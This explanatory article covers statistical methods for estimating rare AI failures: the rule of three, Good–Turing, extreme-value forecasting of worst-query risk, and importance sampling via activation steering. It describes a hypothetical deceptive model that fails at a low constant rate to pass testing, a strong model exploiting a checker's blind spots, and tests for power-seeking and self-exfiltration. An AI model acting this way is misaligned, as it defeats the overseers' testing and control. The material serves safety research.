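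It is reasonable to expect cars with far fewer serious crashes to kill fewer people, but that expectation relies on a prior belief, drawn from human driving, about how deaths relate to injuries. Driverless cars might have fewer crashes of the familiar kinds but a few unusual ones that are more often fatal.

The national death rate is also only a rough comparison, because it includes rural roads and freeways, while Waymo's figures cover city streets. Waymo began offering freeway rides, but Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports that the company paused them nationwide in November after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. Little in the hundreds of millions of miles driven on city streets had pointed to that problem.

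If the cars are much safer than human drivers, better evidence about deaths may come soon. Suppose their true death rate is 80% below the human rate. Over 710 million miles, they would have a 93% chance of three deaths or fewer, which is enough to show with 95% confidence that they beat the human rate. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026, and at that pace it would reach 710 million in a little over two years. The public bears the risk while the company collects this evidence. That may be acceptable for car crashes, since people already accept a higher rate from human drivers, but nobody can gather evidence this way for a failure that must never happen even once.

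### The chance of something nobody has seen

The rule of three bounds the probability of failures that the grader can recognise. Another estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, concerns outcomes that nobody has seen at all. A tester sorts n trials into kinds and counts how many kinds appeared exactly once, a number called f₁. The chance that the next trial shows a new kind is then about

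f₁/n

To see why, suppose a kind appears in any one trial with probability q. The chance that it appears exactly once in n trials is n × q × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected value of f₁, and dividing by n leaves the sum of q × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹. Each term is the chance that a kind is absent from n − 1 trials and then appears in the next one, so the sum is the chance that the next trial shows a new kind.

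Suppose a developer sorts 10,000 runs of an agent by the tools it used and their order, and 40 patterns appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate gives the next run about a 0.4% chance of showing a new pattern. Most new patterns will be harmless, and if the grader can spot every failure and found none, the rule of three gives a tighter bound of 0.03% on the failure rate. The Good–Turing estimate is useful when the grader might not know what to look for, because it measures how much of the system's behaviour the tests have yet to reach.

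Marcel Böhme brought the estimate to software testing in *STADS* (2018), a paper on fuzzing, in which a program feeds millions of randomly generated inputs to another program and checks for crashes. Böhme treats each input like an animal caught in a biologist's trap, and the parts of the code that it runs as its species. If every bug also counts as a species, the chance that the next input reveals a first bug can't exceed the chance that it reveals anything new. A tester can therefore estimate an upper limit on the remaining risk even when no input has caused a crash.

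Böhme's later paper with Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021), found that the standard estimates greatly understate the remaining risk for many fuzzers. These fuzzers keep the inputs that reached new code and generate variations of them, so the mix of inputs changes as testing goes on. Testing chatbots by building on prompts that nearly worked would probably cause the same problem. The estimate also can't detect a kind much rarer than 1/n. If every kind in the sample has appeared at least twice, f₁ is zero and so is the estimate, even if a one-in-a-billion failure exists.

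### Graders that make mistakes

If a grader misses a fraction m of real failures and wrongly flags a fraction f of harmless outputs, the measured failure rate is

p × (1 − m) + (1 − p) × f

When the true failure probability p is far below the false alarm rate f, false alarms account for most of the measured failure rate. If p is one in a million and f is one in 10,000 harmless outputs, about 99% of the flagged outputs are harmless. The measured rate would be almost the same if the system never failed.

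People can check the flagged outputs, but the work grows with the number of tests. A false-alarm rate of one in 10,000 would produce 5.8 million false alarms over 58 billion tests. At a minute each, checking them would take one person almost 50 years of full-time work.

Missed failures are more dangerous, because they make a bad record look clean. If the grader misses half of all failures, the rule of three's upper bound on the failure rate doubles from 3/n to 6/n. The developer can estimate the grader's miss rate by planting known failures among the test outputs. If the grader catches all 100 of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3% on its miss rate, provided that real failures resemble the planted ones.

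A capable system might produce failures that its grader can't recognise. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* considers a weaker, trusted model that checks the actions of a stronger one. If the checker has at least a small chance of noticing any catastrophic action, a dangerous system will still have a higher measured failure rate than a safe one, unless false alarms hide the difference. But if the checker has no chance of noticing some catastrophic actions, and the stronger model knows which ones, it could take them and keep a perfect record.

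A measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. In the Insurance Institute's study, researchers judged that 22% of 736 reported crashes involving automated vehicles were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report to the police. Counting all 736 would have made the crash rate about four and a half times as high.

In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini noted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and the grader mattered more. The same is true of language models, because generating a million answers is now much easier than judging them correctly.

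### Stopping when the results look good

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests on a model, adjusts the model if any test fails, and repeats this until a version passes all 1,000. The developer then reports no failures in 1,000 tests and an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the failure probability. If the adjustments did nothing and the true failure probability was 3 in 1,000 throughout, each attempt had a 5% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of 20 attempts passes is 64%. The same thing happens if the developer trains 20 versions and releases the one with the cleanest record.

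Successful repairs reduce this problem, but the developer can't assume that a repair succeeded. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a repair can add a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse it can make the program. The repaired program is also different from the one tested earlier, and in their view the only way to gain confidence in the repair is to run the repaired program for a long time without failure.

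If the developer runs a single series of tests and stops at any point before the first failure, the bound of 3/n is still valid. It would be wrong only if the system had passed more than 3/p tests in a row, which happens 5% of the time. The bound becomes unreliable when the developer discards runs that failed.

A developer who plans for repeated attempts can correct for them with a modest increase in the bound. If the plan allows up to 20 versions, testing each at a standard of 0.25% instead of 5% keeps the overall chance of passing any version that is worse than its bound below 5%. The bound then rises from 3/n to 6/n. The correction works only if the developer reports how many versions it tested, and each version needs fresh test queries, because a model adjusted to pass one set may still fail on similar queries.

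### A constant rate too low to notice

The Alignment Research Center argues that a hostile model pretending to be safe doesn't need to tell training from deployment, because deployment usually involves more trials. The model could misbehave with a constant probability low enough to escape notice in training but high enough to make a catastrophe likely eventually.

How well this could work depends on the ratio of service trials to test trials. For a system that faces M tests and then N trials in service, the chance of passing every test and then failing at least once is

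e^(−pM) × (1 − e^(−pN))

This chance is highest when p = ln(1 + N/M)/N, which gives the following results.

| Service trials per test | Chance of passing every test | Chance of a failure in service | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/58 | 37% | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 10 | 79% | 91% | 72% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 99.9% | 99.2% |

Suppose a system is used N times in service, a thousand times for every test it was given. If its probability of failure per use is about 7/N, there is a more than 99% chance that it will pass every test and then fail at least once in service. A year of ChatGPT messages after a million tests would mean almost a million uses per test.

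The same arithmetic applies to a harmless system with a rare random fault, and it doesn't show that any model behaves this way on purpose. The Alignment Research Center argues only that such behaviour is possible. To follow this strategy, a model would need some way to act at random about once in a hundred billion trials without knowing how many trials it would face, and training might remove the tendency for unrelated reasons. The rule of three can't establish whether a model has such a tendency unless the tests greatly outnumber the uses, so the Alignment Research Center and others are looking for methods that need far fewer samples.

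## Forecasting the worst case from the worst cases seen

A failure-free record doesn't show which tests came close to failing, but a developer can find out by measuring each query's elicitation probability. Jones and colleagues use the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest one in a deployment hundreds of times larger. Their method relies on extreme value theory, which hydrologists also use to estimate the size of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels.

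### How the largest value grows

The average of many independent values follows a bell curve, almost whatever the distribution of the individual values. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is a similar result for the largest of many values. If the distribution of the maximum, suitably rescaled, settles into a fixed shape as the sample grows, that shape belongs to one of three families. The family depends on how quickly values become rarer as they get larger.

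| Family | Example | Value that 1 in 1,000 exceeds | 1 in a million | 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | Exponential: a share e⁻ˣ of values exceeds x | 6.9 | 13.8 | 20.7 |
| Fréchet | Power law: a share 1/x³ exceeds x | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Weibull | Any value from 0 to 1 equally likely | 0.999 | 0.999999 | 0.999999999 |

Each thousandfold increase in rarity adds 6.9 to the value in the Gumbel example and multiplies it by ten in the Fréchet example. In the Weibull example, the values approach an upper limit. Quantities with a bell-shaped distribution, such as human height, also belong to the Gumbel family.

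The Gumbel shape follows from a calculation like the one for aggregate risk. With exponential values, the chance that one value exceeds log n + x is e⁻ˣ/n, where log is the natural logarithm. The chance that all n values stay below that level is

(1 − e⁻ˣ/n)ⁿ ≈ exp(−e⁻ˣ)

The right-hand side no longer contains n. The maximum grows as log n, but the spread around it stays the same, which makes extrapolation possible.

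### From ten scores to a forecast

Suppose a developer tests 999 queries and measures the elicitation probability p of each. The method turns each probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

A higher probability always gives a higher score. One in a trillion becomes −3.3, one in 10,000 becomes −2.2, one half becomes 0.37 and 99% becomes 4.6. Because scores can take any value from minus to plus infinity, a line drawn through them never gives a probability above 1.

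The developer then keeps the ten highest scores and estimates how rare each one is. The highest of m scores counts as a one-in-(m + 1) event, the second highest as two in (m + 1), and so on. With invented numbers, the list might look like this.

| Rank | Elicitation probability | Score ψ | Estimated share of queries at or above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | −2.22 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 50,000 | −2.38 | 1 in 500 |
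| 3 | 1 in 500,000 | −2.57 | 1 in 333 |
| 4 | 1 in 2 million | −2.67 | 1 in 250 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.3 million | −2.71 | 1 in 200 |
| 6 | 1 in 10 million | −2.78 | 1 in 167 |
| 7 | 1 in 33 million | −2.85 | 1 in 143 |
| 8 | 1 in 100 million | −2.91 | 1 in 125 |
| 9 | 1 in 125 million | −2.93 | 1 in 111 |
| 10 | 1 in 250 million | −2.96 | 1 in 100 |

Next comes a straight line. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. The method assumes that for high scores

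log S(ψ) = aψ + b

and finds a and b by least squares from the ten points. Here a = −2.97 and b = −13.42. To forecast the worst of n queries, the developer extends the line to the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting S equal to 1/n and solving gives

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

For 100,000 queries, Q = −(11.51 − 13.42)/(−2.97) = −0.64. Reversing the transformation, p = exp(−e^(−Q)), gives 15%.

| Number of queries | Forecast for the worst query's elicitation probability |
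|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 7,700 |
| 10,000 | 1.6% |
| 100,000 | 15% |
| 1,000,000 | 42% |

If the developer had drawn one output per query, the chance of seeing any failure in the test would have been about 0.01%. If it saw none, the rule of three would have bounded the failure rate at 0.3%, which is consistent with anywhere from 0 to 300 failures in 100,000 queries. The line gives a definite estimate, but it relies on an untested assumption about queries.

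The straight line comes from the Gumbel distribution. If μ is its location and β its spread, the share of values above x is 1 − exp(−e^(−(x−μ)/β)). For large x this is almost exactly e^(−(x−μ)/β), whose logarithm, −x/β + μ/β, is a straight line in x. Jones and colleagues give two reasons to expect the Gumbel family rather than one of the others. First, many distributions lead to it. Second, searching for the worst of n queries resembles training a model for longer, where the logarithm of the model's error falls steadily with the logarithm of the amount of training. The second reason is only an analogy, so the case for the method rests mainly on how accurate its forecasts are.

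### Three forecasts from one line

The *worst-query risk* is the highest elicitation probability among the n queries, forecast above at 15%. It matters most when someone may find the worst query and send it repeatedly.

The *behaviour frequency* is the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold. To estimate it, the developer uses the line in reverse, starting from the threshold's score and finding how rare higher scores are. In the example, a threshold of one half has a score of 0.37, and according to the line about one query in two million scores higher.

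Jones and colleagues estimate the aggregate risk by simulation. They draw n elicitation probabilities at random, using measured values for ordinary queries and the line for queries too rare for the test to contain, and combine them with the product formula. In the example, the aggregate risk over 100,000 queries is about 58%, and about 98% of the expected failures come from queries riskier than any in the test.

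All of these are forecasts of random quantities. Even if the line in the example were exactly right, the worst of 100,000 queries would fall anywhere between 6% and 50% in nine deployments out of ten. Angell and colleagues therefore ask a slightly different question, namely how likely it is that the worst of n queries exceeds a threshold τ:

1 − P(p ≤ τ)ⁿ

Here P(p ≤ τ) is the chance that a single random query stays at or below the threshold. They took 7,725 of their reworded requests and used 30% of them to predict this chance for the other 70%. The predictions were close at several thresholds, but this was a short extrapolation, since the larger set was 2.3 times the size of the smaller one.

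### How the forecasts did

Jones and colleagues tested the method first on misuse. For each of ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological agents, they had a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training write 100,000 queries meant to draw out a particular piece of information. They dropped any query that already contained the answer's keyword. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models from which Anthropic had trained them.

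Sampling enough outputs for so many queries would have taken too much computation, so most of the experiments instead calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence, or of its keyword, directly from the model's token scores. Each forecast was made from a small evaluation set of 100 to 1,000 queries and compared with the result measured on a separate deployment set of 10,000 to 90,000.

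For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to *all* the scores in the evaluation set and calculated the expected maximum from it. They call this the log-normal method. The errors below are average distances in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Gumbel line through the top ten | Log-normal method |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
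| Behaviour frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, up to 500,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The bell curve does badly because hundreds of ordinary queries determine its shape, and they reveal little about the extreme ones. For behaviour frequency, its error grew from 3.3 with 100 test queries to 4.0 with 1,000, while the line's error shrank slightly. The 500,000-query deployments are partly artificial, because Jones and colleagues built them by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 queries.

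An average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, which is a good result given that the probabilities being forecast ranged over tens of orders of magnitude. The errors were uneven, though. Of the worst-query forecasts, 72% were within one order of magnitude of the truth. If that figure and the average cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. Forecasts from larger tests were more accurate. With 1,000 queries, the average error was between 1.2 and 1.5 orders of magnitude, and 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within one order of magnitude.

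For safety, the direction of an error matters as much as its size. The line underestimated the worst-query risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal method, whose underestimates also tended to be larger.

In an experiment closer to real failures, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 outputs for each of 10,000 queries to Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted an output as harmful if the keyword appeared anywhere in it. They used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the failure rate of the worst query among up to 10,000, with an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. The hardest cases were those in which no test query failed more than half the time but some deployment query did, and they correctly forecast this 75% of the time.

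Jones and colleagues also studied failures that nobody is trying to provoke. Developers often give a model a system prompt that assigns it a role, such as a medical or sales assistant, and some roles might make bad choices more likely. The researchers had a model write about 100,000 system prompts and asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each. Forty-one questions concerned power-seeking, 33 self-preservation and 33 self-exfiltration, which means the model copying itself or important information outside its developer's control. In one question, the model chooses between analysing a government agency's existing policies and writing new ones, and writing new ones counts as power-seeking.

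Here the worst-query forecasts were off by an average of 0.05 in probability, compared with 0.12 for the log-normal method. The gap narrowed when no system prompt in the test had made the bad answer the more likely one, which is when a forecast is most useful. In those cases the errors were 0.14 for the worst-query forecasts and 0.18 for the log-normal method. The two methods did about equally well at forecasting averages over random groups of ten questions. Jones and colleagues also acknowledge that answers to multiple-choice questions may be a poor guide to what a model does when it can act freely.

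Forecasts can also help a tester with a fixed budget choose between generating many queries with a cheap model and fewer with an expensive one, by predicting which option will find the worse query. They picked the better option 63% of the time, only slightly more than the 54% from always choosing the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than two orders of magnitude, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

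### Why the forecasts lean high

Even a developer who knew Q(n) exactly would underestimate the worst of n queries 63% of the time, because on average one of the n queries exceeds Q(n), which gives a 63% chance that at least one does. The Gumbel line underestimated only 34% of the time, so something must push its forecasts upwards. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, attribute this to the ranks.

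The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as a one-in-1,000 score. Its true rarity varies by chance, but averages about one in 1,800 on the logarithmic scale used for the fit. The second highest score is on average about one in 650, while the method places it at one in 500. The tenth highest is on average about one in 105, close to the one in 100 the method assigns. The top points therefore sit too high on the plot, and a line fitted through them rises too steeply.

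This error grows as the line extends farther. With ten scores and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast equals the worst score expected from about 4.6 times as many queries as the deployment has. Jones and colleagues had already found that their overestimates grew with the length of the forecast, but they did not give this explanation. Schwarzer and Niekum derive adjusted ranks that exactly remove the average bias from this source, whatever the distribution. Random error remains, because ten scores from a different test would give a different line.

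Overestimating a danger is safer than underestimating it, but Schwarzer and Niekum advise against relying on the overestimate as a safety margin, because its size depends on the number of scores, the length of the forecast and the shape of the tail. The overestimate grows if high scores become rare faster than the line assumes, as they do for a bell curve, and can become an underestimate if they become rare more slowly.

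### When a kind of query is missing from the test

The most dangerous errors arise when the riskiest queries in service are of a different kind from those in the test. The chance that the test contains no query of that kind and the deployment contains at least one follows the same formula as for a fault that passes every test and then appears in service. Suppose one query in 10,000 is in a language neglected in safety training, and such queries produce the failure 90% of the time. With a test of 1,000 queries and a deployment of 100,000, there is a 90% chance that the test contains none of them and the deployment contains at least one. In the worked example, the line would still forecast a 15% chance of failure for the worst query and fewer than one failure in total. The worst query would actually fail 90% of the time, and queries in the neglected language alone would add about nine failures.

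Fitting a better curve to the ten scores would not help, because they contain no information about the other kind of query. In their summary for general readers, Jones and colleagues compare their method to measuring a lake's temperature at a few shallow depths and using the pattern to predict how cold it is farther down. That prediction can fail in summer, when many lakes have a warm upper layer that gives way to much colder water within a few metres, because readings from the upper layer alone would not reveal the change.

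Schwarzer and Niekum found errors of this dangerous sort with real prompts. They took messages marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of conversations people had with ChatGPT, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven open models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In an example chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts for 2,050 others was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low, although the second set was only about eight times as large.

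The results probably differ from those of the Claude experiments because real users' queries are more varied. Jones and colleagues generated all their queries about a given substance with the same model and the same instruction, so even a small test was likely to include every important kind of query. The WildChat result is good evidence that forecasts from real traffic can underestimate risk. But it concerns a mild failure and only the first word of a reply, so it gives little indication of how large the error would be for catastrophic failures.

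Comparing test queries with real ones does not guarantee an accurate forecast either. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard measures of overall difference and still have worst cases that are arbitrarily far apart. Their proof adds a fraction 2/N of very risky queries to an otherwise identical set. As N grows, the overall difference becomes negligible, but the worst of N queries changes completely.

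If queries above any high score are at most ten times as common in service as in the test, a developer can allow for the difference by forecasting for 10n queries instead of n. In the worked example, this raises the forecast for 100,000 queries from 15% to 42%. However, the test itself cannot establish the bound of ten, and the bound fails if service includes a risky kind of query that the test distribution lacks altogether.

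### Training a model to fail predictably

If a model's behaviour on common queries gives no information about its behaviour on rare ones, no forecasting method that uses only common queries can work. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model instead of the method. They randomly split a large set of queries into a small part to represent the test and a large part to represent deployment. They fit the line to the small part, measure how far its forecast is from the worst scores in the large part, and adjust the model's weights to reduce that error. They use a new random split at every step because the model overfitted when the split was fixed.

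This training can make a model more predictable by making it fail more often. In one run without safeguards, the squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33 while the highest chance of failure rose from about 11% to over 50%. The main version of the method prevents this by using only adjustments that would lower a query's risk score. A penalty also keeps the model's ordinary behaviour close to what it was before training.

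The first of two main experiments is a password game. The system prompt gives a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, a secret password and an instruction never to reveal it, and users try to extract it. Nearly all the prompts are moderately tricky, but 0.32% are attacks that a computer search had optimised against the model, so a test of 44 prompts usually contains none and a deployment of 891 usually contains at least one. On passwords not used in training, the method cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. Training the model simply to leak less and correcting the forecast without changing the model each cut it by a factor of less than 6. Both kinds of training lowered the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude.

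In the second experiment, an agent moves through a small grid towards a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts contain many traps. A test of 96 layouts usually has none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 has about three. The forecast's squared error fell by a factor of 14, no better than the factor of 15 from ordinary training for a higher reward. After an additional correction to the forecast, the factor was 52, against 26 for ordinary training. The agent also reached its goal more efficiently than before, and its worst loss compared with perfect play fell to less than a third of its earlier value.

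A gentler version, for developers who don't want to alter a model much, cut the squared error by a factor of 4.4 in the password game and 3.2 on the toxic WildChat prompts. An earlier attempt to use the main version on those prompts ruined the models' replies because the penalty meant to preserve ordinary behaviour acted at the wrong point in the output.

Training against a measurement can also make it unreliable. A model that learns not to begin its reply with the password might give it away a few words later. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this with 8,064 longer replies from each of the original and trained versions of a four-billion-parameter model. The original leaked the password in 388 replies, and the trained version leaked it in none.

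The more serious limit is that the training sets contained the rare attacks and the trapped layouts. The method trains a model to handle a rare kind of query so that later small tests give accurate forecasts. This requires existing examples of that kind, so the method offers no clear protection against kinds that nobody has thought of. The models were also small, with at most eight billion parameters.

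### How far the line can reach

Even if test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, the forecast depends on the tail staying straight from the scale of the test to the scale of deployment. The three families of tails differ in a number called the shape, ξ, which is zero for the Gumbel family, positive for tails that thin out more slowly and negative for tails with an upper limit.

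Measuring ξ takes a lot of data. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) scored the toxicity of language models' replies. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise ξ by 0.28, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was 0.009. The first tests had passed a standard check of whether the fitted curve matched the data, so the check did not catch the error. Zhou gives the standard error of an estimate of ξ as roughly (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of high scores used. For the ten scores that Jones and colleagues use, that is about 0.3.

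An error of that size has large consequences. To see them, keep the height and slope of the line in the worked example at one query in 1,000 and let the tail bend beyond that point according to its shape:

Q(n) = Q(1,000) + 0.34 × ((n/1,000)^ξ − 1)/ξ

Here 0.34 is −1/a, the rate at which the score rises with log n. As ξ goes to zero, the formula approaches the straight line.

| Shape ξ | Forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries | Worst of a billion |
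|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 2% | 5% |
| 0 | 15% | 92% |
| +0.3 | 73% | practically 100% |

Ten scores are hardly enough to tell these rows apart. The results on Claude suggest that the middle row is often about right for forecasts that reach a hundred times beyond the test. Zhou's final estimates of the shape ξ are also near zero. The toxicity scores, which lie between 0 and 1, first seemed to have very heavy tails, with ξ around 1, but this was because they piled up near their upper limit. After a transformation that removed the limit, as −log(−log p) also does, ξ lay between 0 and −0.18 for all four models. This support is indirect because the scores measured how toxic single replies were, not elicitation probabilities.

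Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, because they had to measure the true values for comparison. They expect the method to carry over to billions of queries, since this takes only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. But going from a thousand queries to a billion spans six orders of magnitude, twice the longest range they tested, and the table suggests how quickly small errors in shape grow over that distance. The method also assumes an unchanging distribution. Attackers who change their queries in response to the model's answers would break that assumption, and the experiments did not include any.

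A developer can extrapolate less far by continuing to measure after release. Jones and colleagues propose tracking the highest elicitation probability in live traffic and refitting the line as queries arrive, so that a forecast for the next tenfold increase in traffic draws on every query so far, including the newest kinds. The sample would still lack any kind of query too rare to have appeared yet.

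## Making rare failures common and correcting for it

Forecasts from the worst test queries require each query's elicitation probability, and small probabilities take many samples to measure. After n samples, the relative error of a measured probability p is roughly 1/√(np), so measuring a probability of one in a million to within about 10% takes about 100 million samples of a single query. *Importance sampling* reduces the number of samples needed by drawing outputs from an altered model that fails often and then correcting for the alteration.

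### The identity

Let P(o) be the probability that the original model gives output o to a query, and Q(o) the probability that the altered model does. The elicitation probability is the sum of P(o) × B(o) over all outputs, where B(o) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Multiplying and dividing each term by Q(o) leaves the sum unchanged:

p_elicit = Σ P(o) B(o) = Σ Q(o) × [P(o)/Q(o)] × B(o)

The right-hand side is an average over the altered model's outputs, so a developer can estimate it by drawing N outputs from that model, summing P(o)/Q(o) over the failures, and dividing by N. Both probabilities are products of token probabilities, so the ratio is easy to calculate.

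In the toy example with "Sorry" and "Sure", the original model says "Sure" one time in 10,000. Suppose an altered model says it half the time. Each "Sure" has a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If 50 of 100 samples begin with "Sure", the estimate is 50 × 0.0002/100 = 0.0001, the true rate. The estimate's typical error is about 10%. Sampling the original model would take about a million samples to match that accuracy.

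The estimate is *unbiased* (its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true probability) as long as the altered model gives a positive probability to every failure the original can produce.

### How an unbiased estimate can be badly wrong

Now suppose the original model also begins with "Well" with probability 9 in 10,000, and that this leads to the same harmful help. The true failure probability is then 0.001. The altered model still begins with "Sure" half the time, but it begins with "Well" only once in a million samples.

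In 9,999 out of 10,000 experiments with 100 samples each, no reply begins with "Well", and the estimate is about 0.0001, ten times too low. In the remaining experiment, one "Well" appears with a weight of 0.0009/0.000001 = 900, and the estimate is about 9, which is impossible for a probability. The estimates still average 0.001, the true value, so the method is unbiased even though almost every estimate is wrong.

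Nothing in a typical sample reveals the problem. Every failure has the same weight, 0.0002, and drawing 10,000 samples instead of 100 usually gives the same wrong answer with a smaller apparent error. Yang and colleagues call this problem *under-coverage*, and they split the variance of the estimate into two parts. Relative to the square of the true probability, the variance per sample is

(1 − r)/r + χ²/r

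where r is the share of the altered model's outputs that are failures, and χ² measures how differently the two models divide their probability among the possible failures. When "Sure" is the only failure, r is one half and χ² is zero, so the total is 1. Adding "Well" raises χ² to about 405,000. An estimate accurate to 10% would then take about 81 million samples, compared with about 100,000 from the original model.

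The ideal altered model would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original. Every weight would then equal the true probability of failure, and one sample would be enough to estimate it. Building this model would require already knowing that probability, so researchers look for approximations.

Long outputs make this harder because an output's weight is the product of one factor per token. If the original model gives each of 200 tokens a probability 5% higher than the altered model does, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000.

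### Single tokens in small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling in a deliberately simple setting. They estimated how often a random input makes a transformer with one, two or four layers choose one particular next token. The models always chose the most likely next token, so the output depended only on the input. The inputs came from eight artificial sources, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or random English words.

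Wu and Hilton ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each source to find the true probabilities. They chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. With so few runs, ordinary sampling usually finds no input that produces the target token.

Because the inputs vary here, the methods change how inputs are sampled and leave the model unchanged. One method calculates how much each possible input token would raise the target's score, and makes the helpful tokens more common at each position separately. Another takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring inputs that give the target a high score. The walk can find combinations of tokens that matter together, as when the target becomes likely only if the last two tokens match. The position-by-position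 method did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones. Both beat ordinary sampling and methods that model the network's internal activity.

Importance sampling over inputs works only if the search finds an input that triggers the output. For the rarest targets, the search often found none, so the method returned an estimate of zero. The reference values for the lowest probabilities are also rough, since an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

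### Steering a model towards harmful answers

Angell and colleagues moved to whole replies and real safety-trained models. They kept the query fixed and altered the model by *activation steering*, which changes the activations, the long lists of numbers that a transformer passes from layer to layer as it processes text. They averaged the activations over 128 harmful requests and over 128 harmless ones, and used the difference between the averages as a direction associated with refusing. Subtracting part of the activations' component along this direction makes the model refuse less often, with no further training.

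Strong steering produces many harmful replies, but they tend to be replies that the original model would hardly ever write, so the weights vary wildly. Angell and colleagues use two more settings to keep the altered model close to the original:

- Mixing averages the steered model's token probabilities with the original's at every step. If the original contributes 10% of the mixture, no token's factor in the weight can exceed 10, and no reply that the original can write becomes impossible.
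- Switching uses the steered model only for the first few tokens and the original for the rest. Every factor after the switch is exactly 1. In the toy example, steering the first token alone would be enough.

They choose the settings by the *cross-entropy method*. They draw replies under many randomly chosen settings, weight each harmful reply by how likely it is under the original model, and pick the settings that make those weighted replies most probable. In symbols, they minimise

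−Σ w(o) B(o) log Q(o)

over the possible altered models Q. They did this with a tenth of the StrongREJECT requests and used the chosen settings for all of them. The search can learn only from harmful replies that some random setting produced, so it gives no protection against a kind of failure that never appeared.

Angell and colleagues compared 1,000 weighted samples per request with the 10,000 ordinary samples per request from their earlier experiment. The estimates generally agreed, and importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy, with the largest gain for the rarest faults. With 500 samples it could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000, whereas 500 ordinary samples would contain no failures 95% of the time. It also worked for milder faults, such as flattering the user or inventing facts about the nonexistent "Pacific Tree Octopus".

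The comparison excluded every request whose 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful reply, and those are the requests with the rarest failures. The reference is also weak near the bottom of the remaining range, because one harmful reply in 10,000 is compatible with a true probability anywhere from about 5 in a million to 5 in 10,000. The checks therefore support estimates down to roughly one in 10,000, but not the same method's estimates of one in a billion.

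This matters for the large effect of harmless-looking rewordings, as the estimates for one request show.

| Request about spreading xenophobic attitudes | Original wording | Most harmful rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 9 in 10 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 8 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 in 10,000 | 45% |

The right-hand column is easy to check, because a handful of ordinary samples would show a failure that happens 19% of the time. Angell and colleagues sampled the rewordings with the highest estimates, and the results matched. For the first two rows of the middle column, 10,000 ordinary samples would probably show no failures, which would confirm only that the probability is below about 3 in 10,000. If Phi-4 showed none with the original wording, the rewording would raise its failure probability at least several hundredfold, but the estimated factor of 200,000 depends on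 the steered model having found all the important kinds of harmful reply.

The method needs access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial systems. Angell and colleagues describe how to extend it to models that reason before answering and to multi-turn conversations, but they have not tested either extension. Both extensions would multiply more factors into each importance weight.

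### Changing the weights themselves

Iterative Unalignment, a method from Yang and colleagues, retrains a copy of the model to fail instead of steering its activations along one direction. In each round, they sample a batch of outputs from the copy and adjust its parameters to raise a *surrogate*, a signal that tends to rise as the failure gets closer. If the failure is that a particular word appears, the surrogate is that word's log-probability averaged over the steps of the output. A penalty keeps the copy's token probabilities close to the original's, and it gets stronger when the importance weights in the batch become too uneven. After training, they compute the estimate from a fresh batch of outputs.

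The cross-entropy step in Angell and colleagues' search needs examples of the failure, which may be hard to collect when the failure is very rare. A surrogate can guide a search before the failure has occurred.

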